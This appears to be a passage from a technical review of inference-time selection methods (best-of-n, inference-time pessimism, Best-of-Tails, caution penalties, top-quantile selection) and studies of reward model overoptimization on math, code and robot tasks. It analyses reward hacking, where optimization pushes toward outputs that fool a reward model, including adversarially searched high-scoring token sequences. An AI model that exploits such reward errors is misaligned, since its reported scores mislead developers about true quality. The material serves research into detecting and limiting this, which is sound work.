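*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) introduces *inference-time pessimism*, which applies the chi-squared penalty of the previous section when selecting an output. Its target is the optimum found there, with weight w = (U − t)/β above the threshold t. The method estimates t from a batch of N outputs, then goes through a second batch, accepting each output with probability proportional to w, and returns the first one it accepts. β sets the strength of selection, and N only determines how closely the method matches its target.

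The guarantee compares the method with any better policy a developer might want. It depends on ε², the mean squared error of the reward model on outputs from the base policy, and on the *coverage* C, the comparison policy's mean density ratio, which also appears in the guarantee for χPO. C is large when the comparison policy often produces outputs that the base policy rarely produces.

A simple case shows why both matter. Suppose the comparison policy always returns outputs from a set with base probability p, so that C = 1/p. If the reward model misjudges every output in that set by an amount e, this adds only p · e² to the mean squared error. An average error of ε² therefore leaves room for

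e = ε/√p = √(C · ε²).

Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than a quarter of this. With a well-chosen β and enough draws, inference-time pessimism matches that limit up to a constant factor.

Best-of-n does worse. Their bound on its shortfall has one term that shrinks like C/n, because more draws make a good output more likely to appear, and another that grows like √(n · ε²). The second term arises as in the simple case, because best-of-n can make a badly misjudged output n times as likely. They also construct cases in which the shortfall grows this way, apart from logarithmic factors. Even with the best n, the bound is of order (C · ε²)^(1/3). For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.1, compared with 0.03 for pessimism, ignoring constants and logarithms (own calculation).

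For a fixed β, the guarantee for pessimism holds at every sufficiently large N. Performance can still fall as N grows further, but not below the guaranteed level.

Heavy-tailed errors weaken this guarantee because they can make the average squared error, ε², large or infinite. It is infinite for a power law with ν ≤ 2. In the glitch example it is about 9.9, so the upper bound on the shortfall is above 3, even though true value only ranges from 0 to 1 (own calculation). The theorem also assumes that ε² ≤ 1 and that rewards lie within a known range.

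The rule uses reward magnitudes. Its highest gain in the glitch example is 0.193, the same as found earlier for the chi-squared penalty, and reaching it requires β ≈ 0.28 and about 350 draws per answer. If β is below 0.099, the threshold rises above 1 and the rule returns only glitches (own calculations). More draws will not fix this, because they only bring the procedure closer to a bad target.

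In the main experiment, a small language model (Phi-3-Mini) answered questions from three benchmarks, and four reward models scored its answers. At N = 8,192 on grade-school math, best-of-n with the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base policy, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and pessimism 12.4%. Many of the differences across the tests were within the margin of error. The comparison also favored pessimism because it used the best value of β but not of n. Huang and colleagues suspect the differences were small because answers were graded only as right or wrong. For such rewards, their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal.

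### Adapting to the tail of the scores

Soft best-of-n is "optimistic" in that it trusts the top scores, and inference-time pessimism is more guarded. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose between the two separately for each prompt. Their method first divides all scores by the maximum possible score, so that they lie between 0 and 1. It then computes a number κ from the highest √N scores, using the *Hill estimator*, a standard way to measure how a tail behaves from its most extreme values. An order α follows from

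α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is a constant that the developer sets, and each candidate gets weight (1 + (α − 1) · U/λ)^(1/(α−1)). Here λ plays the role of β. At α close to 1 the weights are exponential, as in soft best-of-n, and at α = 2 they are linear.

Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tail" differently from the rest of this reference. They work with bounded scores and call the tail heavy when many outputs score near the maximum. In that case, their bound on the shortfall favors linear weights. When high scores are rare, which they call a light tail, the bound favors exponential weights, because finding the few good outputs then requires aggressive selection. An isolated, enormous score can therefore count as a light tail and lead to optimism, which is a mistake if the score is false.

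How cautious the method is depends on the maximum possible score the developer enters, which has nothing to do with the quality of the outputs. In the glitch example, suppose there are 1,024 candidates, including one glitch, and κ₀ = 0.1. If the developer enters 100 as the maximum, the glitch's score equals it, so κ is infinite and the weights are linear. If the developer enters 200, κ is only about 0.02 and α is about 1.2, close to the optimistic end. With any λ small enough to distinguish the ordinary outputs, the method then selects the glitch almost every time (own calculations).

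The bound also treats the reward model's average error as fixed, regardless of the tail of the scores, so it gives no reason to think that the tail reveals where the errors are. For example, two reward models could produce the same set of 1,000 scores, with ten far above the rest, even if those ten belong to the best answers under one model and are scoring errors under the other. A method that uses only the scores must treat both cases the same way.

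Gui and colleagues found that this is a problem in practice. In tests of real reward models, they tried to predict where a limit on n would improve accuracy. The spread of the top scores gave an AUC of 0.355. The AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random case where the limit helps above a random case where it doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Statistics that compare scores with correct answers did far better, at 0.983 for the mean true value among top scorers and 0.972 for ordinary ranking accuracy. The interval around 0.355 is wide, from 0.13 to 0.59, because only nine of the 130 cases benefited. They tested a simple measure of spread and not *Best-of-Tails* itself, so the finding is evidence against the idea behind the method more than against the method's results.

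Hsu and colleagues tested *Best-of-Tails* on math and multiple-choice questions, using three base models with two to seven billion parameters, four reward models and up to 1,024 candidates. Plain and soft best-of-n often lost accuracy at large N, and pessimism leveled off early. *Best-of-Tails* generally reached higher accuracy than pessimism without declining at large N. Hsu and colleagues warn that κ is noisy below about 50 candidates, where it rests on only seven scores, and that it can be unreliable when the distribution has several peaks, as it does in a pool with glitches.

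### Penalizing atypical outputs

Every method so far sees nothing but the scores. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, also use the content of the output. Their method, called *caution*, trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers from the base model. The network does this well for answers like those it trained on and badly for unusual ones. Its squared error therefore measures how atypical an answer is, and the method returns the candidate with the highest

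proxy score − λ × (prediction error).

The idea reverses a technique from reinforcement learning in which agents get a bonus for such errors, so that they explore unfamiliar situations.

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on grade-school math problems and also used it on two harder benchmarks. The table shows percent accuracy with 512 candidates.

| Selection by | Grade-school math | Competition math | BigBench-Hard |
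|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Score with penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On grade-school math, plain best-of-n had peaked at 79.3% with fewer candidates, so caution also beat plain best-of-n at its best n. On both harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked best, which suggests its scores there were close to useless or worse. Part of the improvement may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the penalty moved a long wrong answer without the required final line from first place out of 1,000 to 996th, and in another it moved a short, correctly formatted answer from 976th to first.

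The choice of target for the predictor affected accuracy more than the penalty's strength did. On grade-school math, final accuracy was 72.5% when the penalty made up 20% of the combined score, 80.2% at 60%, and 81.0% at 80%. With a predictor that learned to reproduce a random network's output, accuracy never exceeded 74.9%. A more powerful predictor didn't help either, because it also reproduced unusual answers well and so flagged fewer of them.

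Yu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified case where true reward is a linear function of the output's features. Under fairly strong conditions, caution's advantage over best-of-n grows at least as fast as √(ln N), and its shortfall from the best candidate becomes proportionally negligible.

Caution depends on the magnitudes of both the score and the penalty, so a large enough score can still outweigh the penalty. After rescaling to unit variance, a score of 100 in the glitch example is about 31 standard deviations above the best ordinary score. With 80% of the weight on the penalty, the glitch is still selected unless its prediction error is about 8 standard deviations above that of the best competing answer (own calculation). A string of strange characters might well have a prediction error that large, but a typical-looking mistake, such as a fluent wrong answer, would not. A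 brilliant but unusual answer would receive the same penalty as a glitch.

### Win rate instead of mean reward

Huang and colleagues' theoretical case against best-of-n concerns mean reward. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* argues that the *win rate* is often a more natural objective for open-ended tasks. The win rate is the chance that the selected output is truly better than a random one from the base policy, with ties counting half. Developers often evaluate chatbots by comparing outputs, and a numerical true reward may not exist.

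The paper measures the reward model's quality in the same way, by its *pairwise error*, which is the chance that the proxy and the true value rank two random base-policy outputs differently. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it is under the base policy, so its true win rate and its proxy win rate differ by at most n times the pairwise error.

This is a great advantage under heavy tails. In the glitch example, the pairwise error is about 0.001, because only pairs with a glitch can be ranked wrongly, and half of those are ranked correctly by chance. If glitches score 1,000 instead of 100, the pairwise error stays the same, but the mean squared error rises from 9.9 to about 1,000. The squared-error bound was useless on this problem, but the bound based on pairwise error is close to the true value. For n = 10, the proxy's win rate is 10/11, so the true win rate must be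 at least 0.909 − 0.01 = 0.899, and it is actually 0.905 (own calculations).

The main theorem bounds how far best-of-n's win rate can fall below any comparison policy's. The bound is the pairwise error multiplied by n and a logarithmic factor, plus roughly the comparison policy's probability in excess of n times the base policy's. The paper also proves that no selection method can do better by more than a logarithmic factor, so well-tuned best-of-n is practically optimal for win rate. The cases where it is suboptimal for mean reward depend on rare outputs whose rewards are very far off, and these outputs barely affect win rate.

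Best-of-n still causes reward hacking when n is too large, so the paper proposes a variant that draws N candidates and picks one at random from the N/M with the highest scores. This is the sampled form of top-quantile selection described earlier, with q = 1/M. The paper derives it differently, as the optimal policy when any probability above M times the base policy's incurs a penalty equal to the full reward range, which is large enough that exceeding the limit never improves the objective.

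The variant's guarantee has M in place of n, plus a term that shrinks like 1/N, so extra draws do not weaken it. Like every form of top-quantile selection, the variant depends only on ranks. In the glitch example, a random choice among the top 316 of 10,000 candidates still achieves the best gain found earlier, about 0.469 (own calculation). Inference-time pessimism uses the magnitudes of the scores, so it can do worse on win rate by an arbitrarily large factor. M still needs tuning, because too large a value leads to overoptimization. According to the paper, plain best-of-n will therefore probably remain the usual choice where a developer can tune n.

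A win rate counts a narrow loss and a catastrophe equally, so it is a poor objective when true value has a heavy lower tail. Suppose each glitch in the example were harmful, with a true value of −1,000. Selecting from the top 1/22 of outputs would give a win rate of about 0.96, close to the best possible for this rule. But mean true value would fall from −0.5 to −21, because glitches would become 22 times as common. Among top-quantile policies, the highest mean would come from not selecting at all (own calculations).

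## Tests on real reward models

### A gold model in place of human judges

Measuring the true gain requires knowing the true value of the outputs, and paying people to judge enough of them is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this cost by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treating its scores as the truth. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n or with PPO, and most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

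The gold score rose at first and later fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. Two curves, each with its own fitted coefficients a and b, describe the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

The coefficient b controls the decline, and it was smaller for larger proxies. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. A curve that peaks at 3 nats, or about 54 draws, would return to zero at 12 nats, or about 440,000 draws. For reinforcement learning, the ratio is e² ≈ 7.4 instead of four (own calculations). Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

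PPO used far more KL than best-of-n but reached a higher peak gold score. At a given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

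If true value and error were independent Gaussians, the expected gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. Its fall therefore implies either a different error distribution or errors that depend on true value. Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy that has learned to prefer longer answers may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They also consider it possible that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

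The best-of-n curve gives some evidence against independent heavy-tailed errors. Such errors can reduce the gain from best-of-n to zero but never below it, so the curve would have to flatten as it fell toward zero. The fitted parabola instead gets steeper and crosses zero. This evidence is only suggestive, because the part below zero may lie outside the tested range. The set-up also cannot detect errors that the proxy shares with the gold model.

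### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the analysis to DPO and similar methods, measuring quality by win rates as judged by GPT-4. The reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, which is essentially the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve, so the exact form of the decline is less certain than the two formulas suggest.

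The 2022 experiments also left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. More data helped, but the coefficients followed no clean pattern, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simple model. True values are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a developer has M comparisons, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. Then

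true gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. A KL budget much above ln(pM) therefore brings no further gain and only increases the risk of overoptimization.

The test used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. Best-of-n and the KL-penalized optimum were both computed from 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, the latter by reweighting the responses exponentially. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 99.0% for a curve in ln M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Raising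 M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(ln M) by only 40% (own calculation), so the peak gain grows slowly with more preference data.

The same form fitted the curves for both selection methods about equally well, but this does not show which method gained more. The experiment was not designed to produce heavy-tailed errors, and Aouad and colleagues did not measure the tails of their proxies.

### The tails of open reward models

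Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the scores from two open reward models. One is based on the language model Pythia and has 1.4 billion parameters, and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, has 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat.

They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which for a power law with tail index ν approaches 1/ν at more extreme values. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores for text written by Llama. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. One outlier suggested a heavy tail, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 at the highest values, which for a power law would mean a tail index of 5. But a standard Gaussian also gives about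 0.16 for its top 2% (own calculation), so the estimate is weak evidence of a heavy tail. The results for Llama's text matter more, because nobody uses random tokens as a base policy.

Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail. If one output in 100,000 were a glitch, a sample of 16,000 would have an 85% chance of containing none (own calculation). Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-scoring sequences directly, using Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for ordinary Llama text. Llama was extremely unlikely to generate that sequence, which had a log-probability of about −1,340.

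Suppose a policy returned this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama. Its KL divergence would be

0.01 · (ln 0.01 + 1339.70) ≈ 13.35 nats,

and its mean score would rise by 0.01 · (2.2377 + 0.3329) ≈ 0.026. Using the sequence less often doesn't make the exchange any better, since gain and KL shrink almost in proportion, at roughly 0.002 points of reward per nat. For the same 13.35 nats, a policy could restrict itself to the top one in 630,000 of Llama's own answers (own calculations). The low-KL policies in the theory need outputs whose scores are enormous relative to their rarity, and this sequence is nothing like that. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, however, and a better search might find worse ones.

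Light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors, because a huge error normally produces a huge score. But since U = V + X, the score U can be ordinary when an extremely low true value V cancels an extremely high error X. Kwa and colleagues call this combination possible but unusual. It seems less unusual for outputs that can do serious damage. For example, if a program looks fine but deletes the user's files, a reward model that misses the problem gives it a normal score, and the error is as large as the harm.

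Light-tailed scores also protect KL-penalized reinforcement learning more than best-of-n or top-quantile selection. They ensure that a KL-penalized optimum exists, at least for a large enough penalty, and they rule out policies that reach arbitrarily high scores with almost no KL divergence. Best-of-n and top-quantile selection use only the ranking of the scores, so the tail matters much less for them than whether the top-ranked outputs are good, which can't be checked without the outputs' true values.

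### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

Gui and colleagues used five tasks where a program can check the answers: competition math, graduate-level science questions, broad multiple-choice questions, short Python programs and following precise instructions. PPE, a public collection, supplied 32 answers per prompt, with four language models as base policies. Thirteen reward models scored the answers, which made 65 combinations of reward model and task.

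Their *tail reading* is the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring of the 32, minus the share among all 32. In the report's terms, it is the calibration curve averaged over the top eighth, minus μ. The reading was positive or zero in 59 combinations and negative in six, all on the Python task, MBPP+. The table lists those six. Ranking accuracy is how often a reward model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one.

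| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Tail reading (points) | Best n | Accuracy lost from best n to n = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 0.537 | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.514 | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling-7B | 0.387 | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.477 | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |

The evidence is strong for four of them: Eurus, Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron. With Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron, any amount of selection gave worse results than returning a random program. Nemotron has 340 billion parameters, so large size did not prevent the harm. Eurus is the only one of the 65 combinations with a statistically clear rise and fall.

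Heavy tails alone can't explain these failures, because errors that are independent of correctness never make selection worse than a random draw. Selection was worse than that with Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron. Eurus had a ranking accuracy of 0.537, so best-of-2 could gain only about 2 points over a random program. The loss of 5.9 points from best-of-2 to best-of-32 therefore leaves best-of-32 roughly 4 points below a random program (own calculation). In all four clear cases, the reward model's errors must depend on whether the program is correct.

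Starling 7B-alpha is one of the two reward models whose tails Kwa and colleagues measured. Its scores for ordinary Llama text looked normally distributed, but best-of-32 sampling with it lowered accuracy on Python programs by 16.5 points. The two tests used different kinds of text, so its scores for programs could have a different distribution. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that a reward model is safe to optimize because its scores are light-tailed.

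The failures also depend on which model wrote the program. Eurus's tail reading was +13.0 points on programs by Llama 3 8B but −12.7 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The sign also differed between base policies in the other five cases. So even on one task, no single n is safe for a reward model across all base policies.

The overrated programs were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and usually had three more lines. They were slightly more likely to run without syntax errors, to define the requested function and to document it, and more likely to come with explanatory prose. They contained examples or assertions less often. These differences suggest that polish raised the reward models' scores, although Gui and colleagues present them as descriptions, not causes.

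Thirty-two answers per prompt are too few to measure rarer errors. A glitch that affects one answer in a thousand would turn up in only 3% of such sets (own calculation). Gui and colleagues did not try to estimate the tail class of the errors from so few answers. The 59 combinations without a negative reading are therefore reassuring for n up to 32, but not for n = 10,000.

### A failure when the question was missing

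In a second experiment with more answers per problem, the language model Qwen2.5-7B wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 grade-school problems (GSM8K). Four reward models each scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it. With the question included, no reward model showed a statistically clear downturn up to n = 256.

With the answer alone there was one such case, the reward model Tulu-3 8B on MATH-500. Its best n dropped from 64 to 4, and accuracy fell by 6.0 points (interval 3.2 to 8.8) between n = 4 and n = 256. The answers it scored in the top 1% went from 5.4 points better than average to 3.1 points worse. Gui and colleagues ran two controls on the same answers to test whether a reward model needs to know the question to judge an answer.

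| Input to Tulu-3 8B | Ranking accuracy | Top 1% against average (points) | Best n | Fall by n = 256 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.741 | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5, unclear |
| Answer only | 0.581 | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 |
| "[Question omitted]" and answer | 0.698 | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8, unclear |
| Wrong question and answer | 0.613 | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0, unclear |

The failure went away when a placeholder replaced the question, even though this removes the same information as giving the answer alone. In the answer-only condition, the answer also took the place of the user's message, where the reward model normally receives a question, so the changed format probably contributed a good deal to the failure. A preference for longer answers does not explain the failure, because the top-ranked answers in the answer-only condition were shorter than the rest and less likely to contain a marked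 final answer.

As with the Python programs, a top 1% that is worse than average suggests that the errors depend on correctness. A change in format alone may be enough to produce such errors, since the answers, the problems and the reward model all stayed the same.

### Capping n on held-out data

Gui and colleagues then tested whether a developer could catch such failures in advance. For each of the 65 combinations, they split the prompts in half. If the tail reading was negative on one half, they took the best n from that half and applied it to the other. Otherwise they kept n = 32. They then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

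Averaged over all 65 combinations, the cap raised accuracy by 0.85 points over plain best-of-32, with an interval of 0.19 to 1.68. The average is small because the cap changed nothing in most combinations. In the six with a negative reading, it raised accuracy by 9.2 points. The gains for Eurus, Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron remained significant after correction for multiple testing. They were as large as the losses in the table because capping n at 1 or 2 undoes those losses.

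Soft best-of-n on ranks, with its strength tuned on the same halves, gained 0.68 points overall and also 9.2 points in the six bad cases. So once the developer had labeled data for tuning, it hardly mattered whether they used a cap or a softer rule.

The tail reading was not clearly needed, because ranking accuracy predicted where a cap would help about as well, as the earlier comparison of predictors also indicated. Measured by average precision, which suits rare events better, the tail reading scored 0.83 and ranking accuracy 0.75, but the interval for the difference includes zero. Guessing would score 0.07. In principle, the tail reading should predict better than ranking accuracy whenever a reward model is good on average and bad only at the top of its reward range, like the simulated proxy that ranked outputs correctly 83% of the time and still failed. On PPE, the reward models that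 were bad at the top also ranked outputs badly across the rest of the range. We don't yet know whether that holds for stronger reward models and larger n.

### Ten thousand answers per problem

Yano and colleagues tested much larger values of n, using a public dataset with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems covered math, formal proofs and programming contests. Six reward models scored the answers. For each n, they simulated best-of-n 1,000 times by drawing from the 10,000 answers. Best-of-n would have improved quickly with n if a perfect checker had picked the answers, but with the real reward models it often improved more slowly, leveled off or got worse.

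Correct answers had the higher mean score across these tests, but incorrect answers often had the larger variance. With this pattern, best-of-n accuracy rises and then falls as n grows, even if the errors are Gaussian. Yano and colleagues take it as evidence that reward hacking is frequent in practice. Variance is only indirect evidence, though, because scores far below the mean also raise it. Incorrect answers include broken and unfinished ones that score very badly, and these would increase the variance without putting any incorrect answer at the top. Accuracy curves that fall are better evidence, and they were most common with the reward model RAMO.

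For one combination, competition math with answers by Pythia 12B, they also fitted several families of distributions to the scores. With the smallest Skywork reward model, the best family passed a standard test of fit on 65% of problems for correct answers and on 45% for incorrect ones. The families therefore describe most of the scores tolerably well, but their average log-likelihoods were nearly identical, so we can't tell from the fits which kind of tail the reward models have.

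The proposed method decides when to stop drawing without using any labels. After some draws, it fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the scores and treats the component with the higher mean as the correct answers. If the component with the lower mean is wider, the method estimates the turning point from the formula given earlier and stops once the number of draws has passed it, but never before 32 draws. With RAMO, this beat plain best-of-n on the datasets where accuracy eventually fell, and used far fewer samples. It brought no improvement where accuracy kept rising. With 1,024 samples, the method reached an accuracy of 33.9%, compared with at most 32.2% for an earlier stopping rule. With 64 samples or fewer, the two methods were about equally accurate.

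The method's main weakness is its assumption that the higher-scoring component represents correct answers. For four of the reward models that failed on Python programs, incorrect programs usually outscored correct ones, so the method would probably have mistaken the incorrect group for the correct one. Yano and colleagues list such cases as a limitation. A developer could detect the problem with a few hundred labeled answers, but could also use those labels to tune n directly, without this method.

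### Robot control with a flawed simulator

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, applied best-of-n to a robot model that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. In 60 simulated tasks, the robot had to move objects without touching obstacles or people's hands. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short movements. A physics simulator predicted the result of each movement and scored it, with safety and progress weighted equally. The robot carried out the highest-scoring one for five steps before choosing again.

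This design has the advantage that the researchers introduced the errors themselves. They either added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects, or made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. The unaltered simulator gave the true score of each chosen movement. The table shows results over all 60 tasks, with ten runs each.

| Selection | Safe completion | Runs with a violation |
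|---|---|---|
| None (one proposal) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, noisy positions | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Best of 75, arm too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Best of 75, arm too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% |

On average, selection with a flawed simulator did no worse than no selection, but it lost much of the benefit, and nearly all of it with noisy positions. The steep declines in the paper occurred in particular tasks or groups of tasks. When the task was handing over a soda can with noisy positions, safe completion fell from 50% with 5 proposals to 10% with 75. In a group of tasks near people, with the arm too strong, it fell from 82% with 30 proposals to 70% with 75. Khattar and colleagues say they picked these examples after seeing the results. With 18 runs per task instead of ten, the second decline was still present, from 77% to 64%, but a similar decline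 in an obstacle-avoidance group became weaker.

They also counted movements that looked safe in the flawed simulator but were not. At the same saved decisions with noisy positions, a rule that considered only safe-looking movements chose 95 of these unsafe movements from 5 proposals and 161 from 75. No filter based on the simulator's own predictions can remove them. The count for 5 proposals leaves out 268 decisions where none of the first 5 looked safe. Those decisions were probably difficult and may account for part of the rise. With the altered arm, where the number of decisions counted hardly changed, the counts roughly tripled, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42.

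At its best setting in each case, soft best-of-n raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the arm was too weak and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it was too strong. Both differences are about 1.5 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent (own calculation). No single setting was best for all types of error. Reweighting safety and progress after comparing scores with true scores worked well in the tasks near people, but it lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% when the arm was too weak.

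None of these errors had a heavy tail, because the position noise was Gaussian and the scores had fixed limits. But the effect of the noise on the score depends on the situation. A 10 cm error hardly matters when the gripper is far from everything, but it can make a collision look like a near miss when a hand is close by. The study is therefore best read as an example of errors that depend on the true value, and it confirms that selection can go wrong even when the noise is light-tailed.

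### The missing comparison

The evidence from real reward models is thus much stronger for dependent errors than for heavy tails. None of the studies described here tests all three schemes on one heavy-tailed reward with known true value. Aouad and colleagues come closest. They tested best-of-n and the KL-penalized optimum on the same responses, but didn't include top-quantile selection or heavy-tailed rewards. Zhang and colleagues' experiments had heavy-tailed scores, but only for trained policies. Carey tested quantilizers and ordinary reinforcement learning, but not best-of-n.

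Half of the missing experiment would take little compute. With 8,192 saved responses per prompt and a gold score for each, a researcher could add errors with a chosen tail to the scores and compute the results of all three schemes exactly, at KL divergences up to ln 8192 ≈ 9 nats. This would test the formulas on realistic true values, but it would not show whether real reward models make such errors.

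That second half needs larger samples. A developer must score about 300,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that affects one output in 100,000 (own calculation). Only the few hundred highest-scoring outputs would then need careful checking, because any error large enough to matter for selection must be among them.
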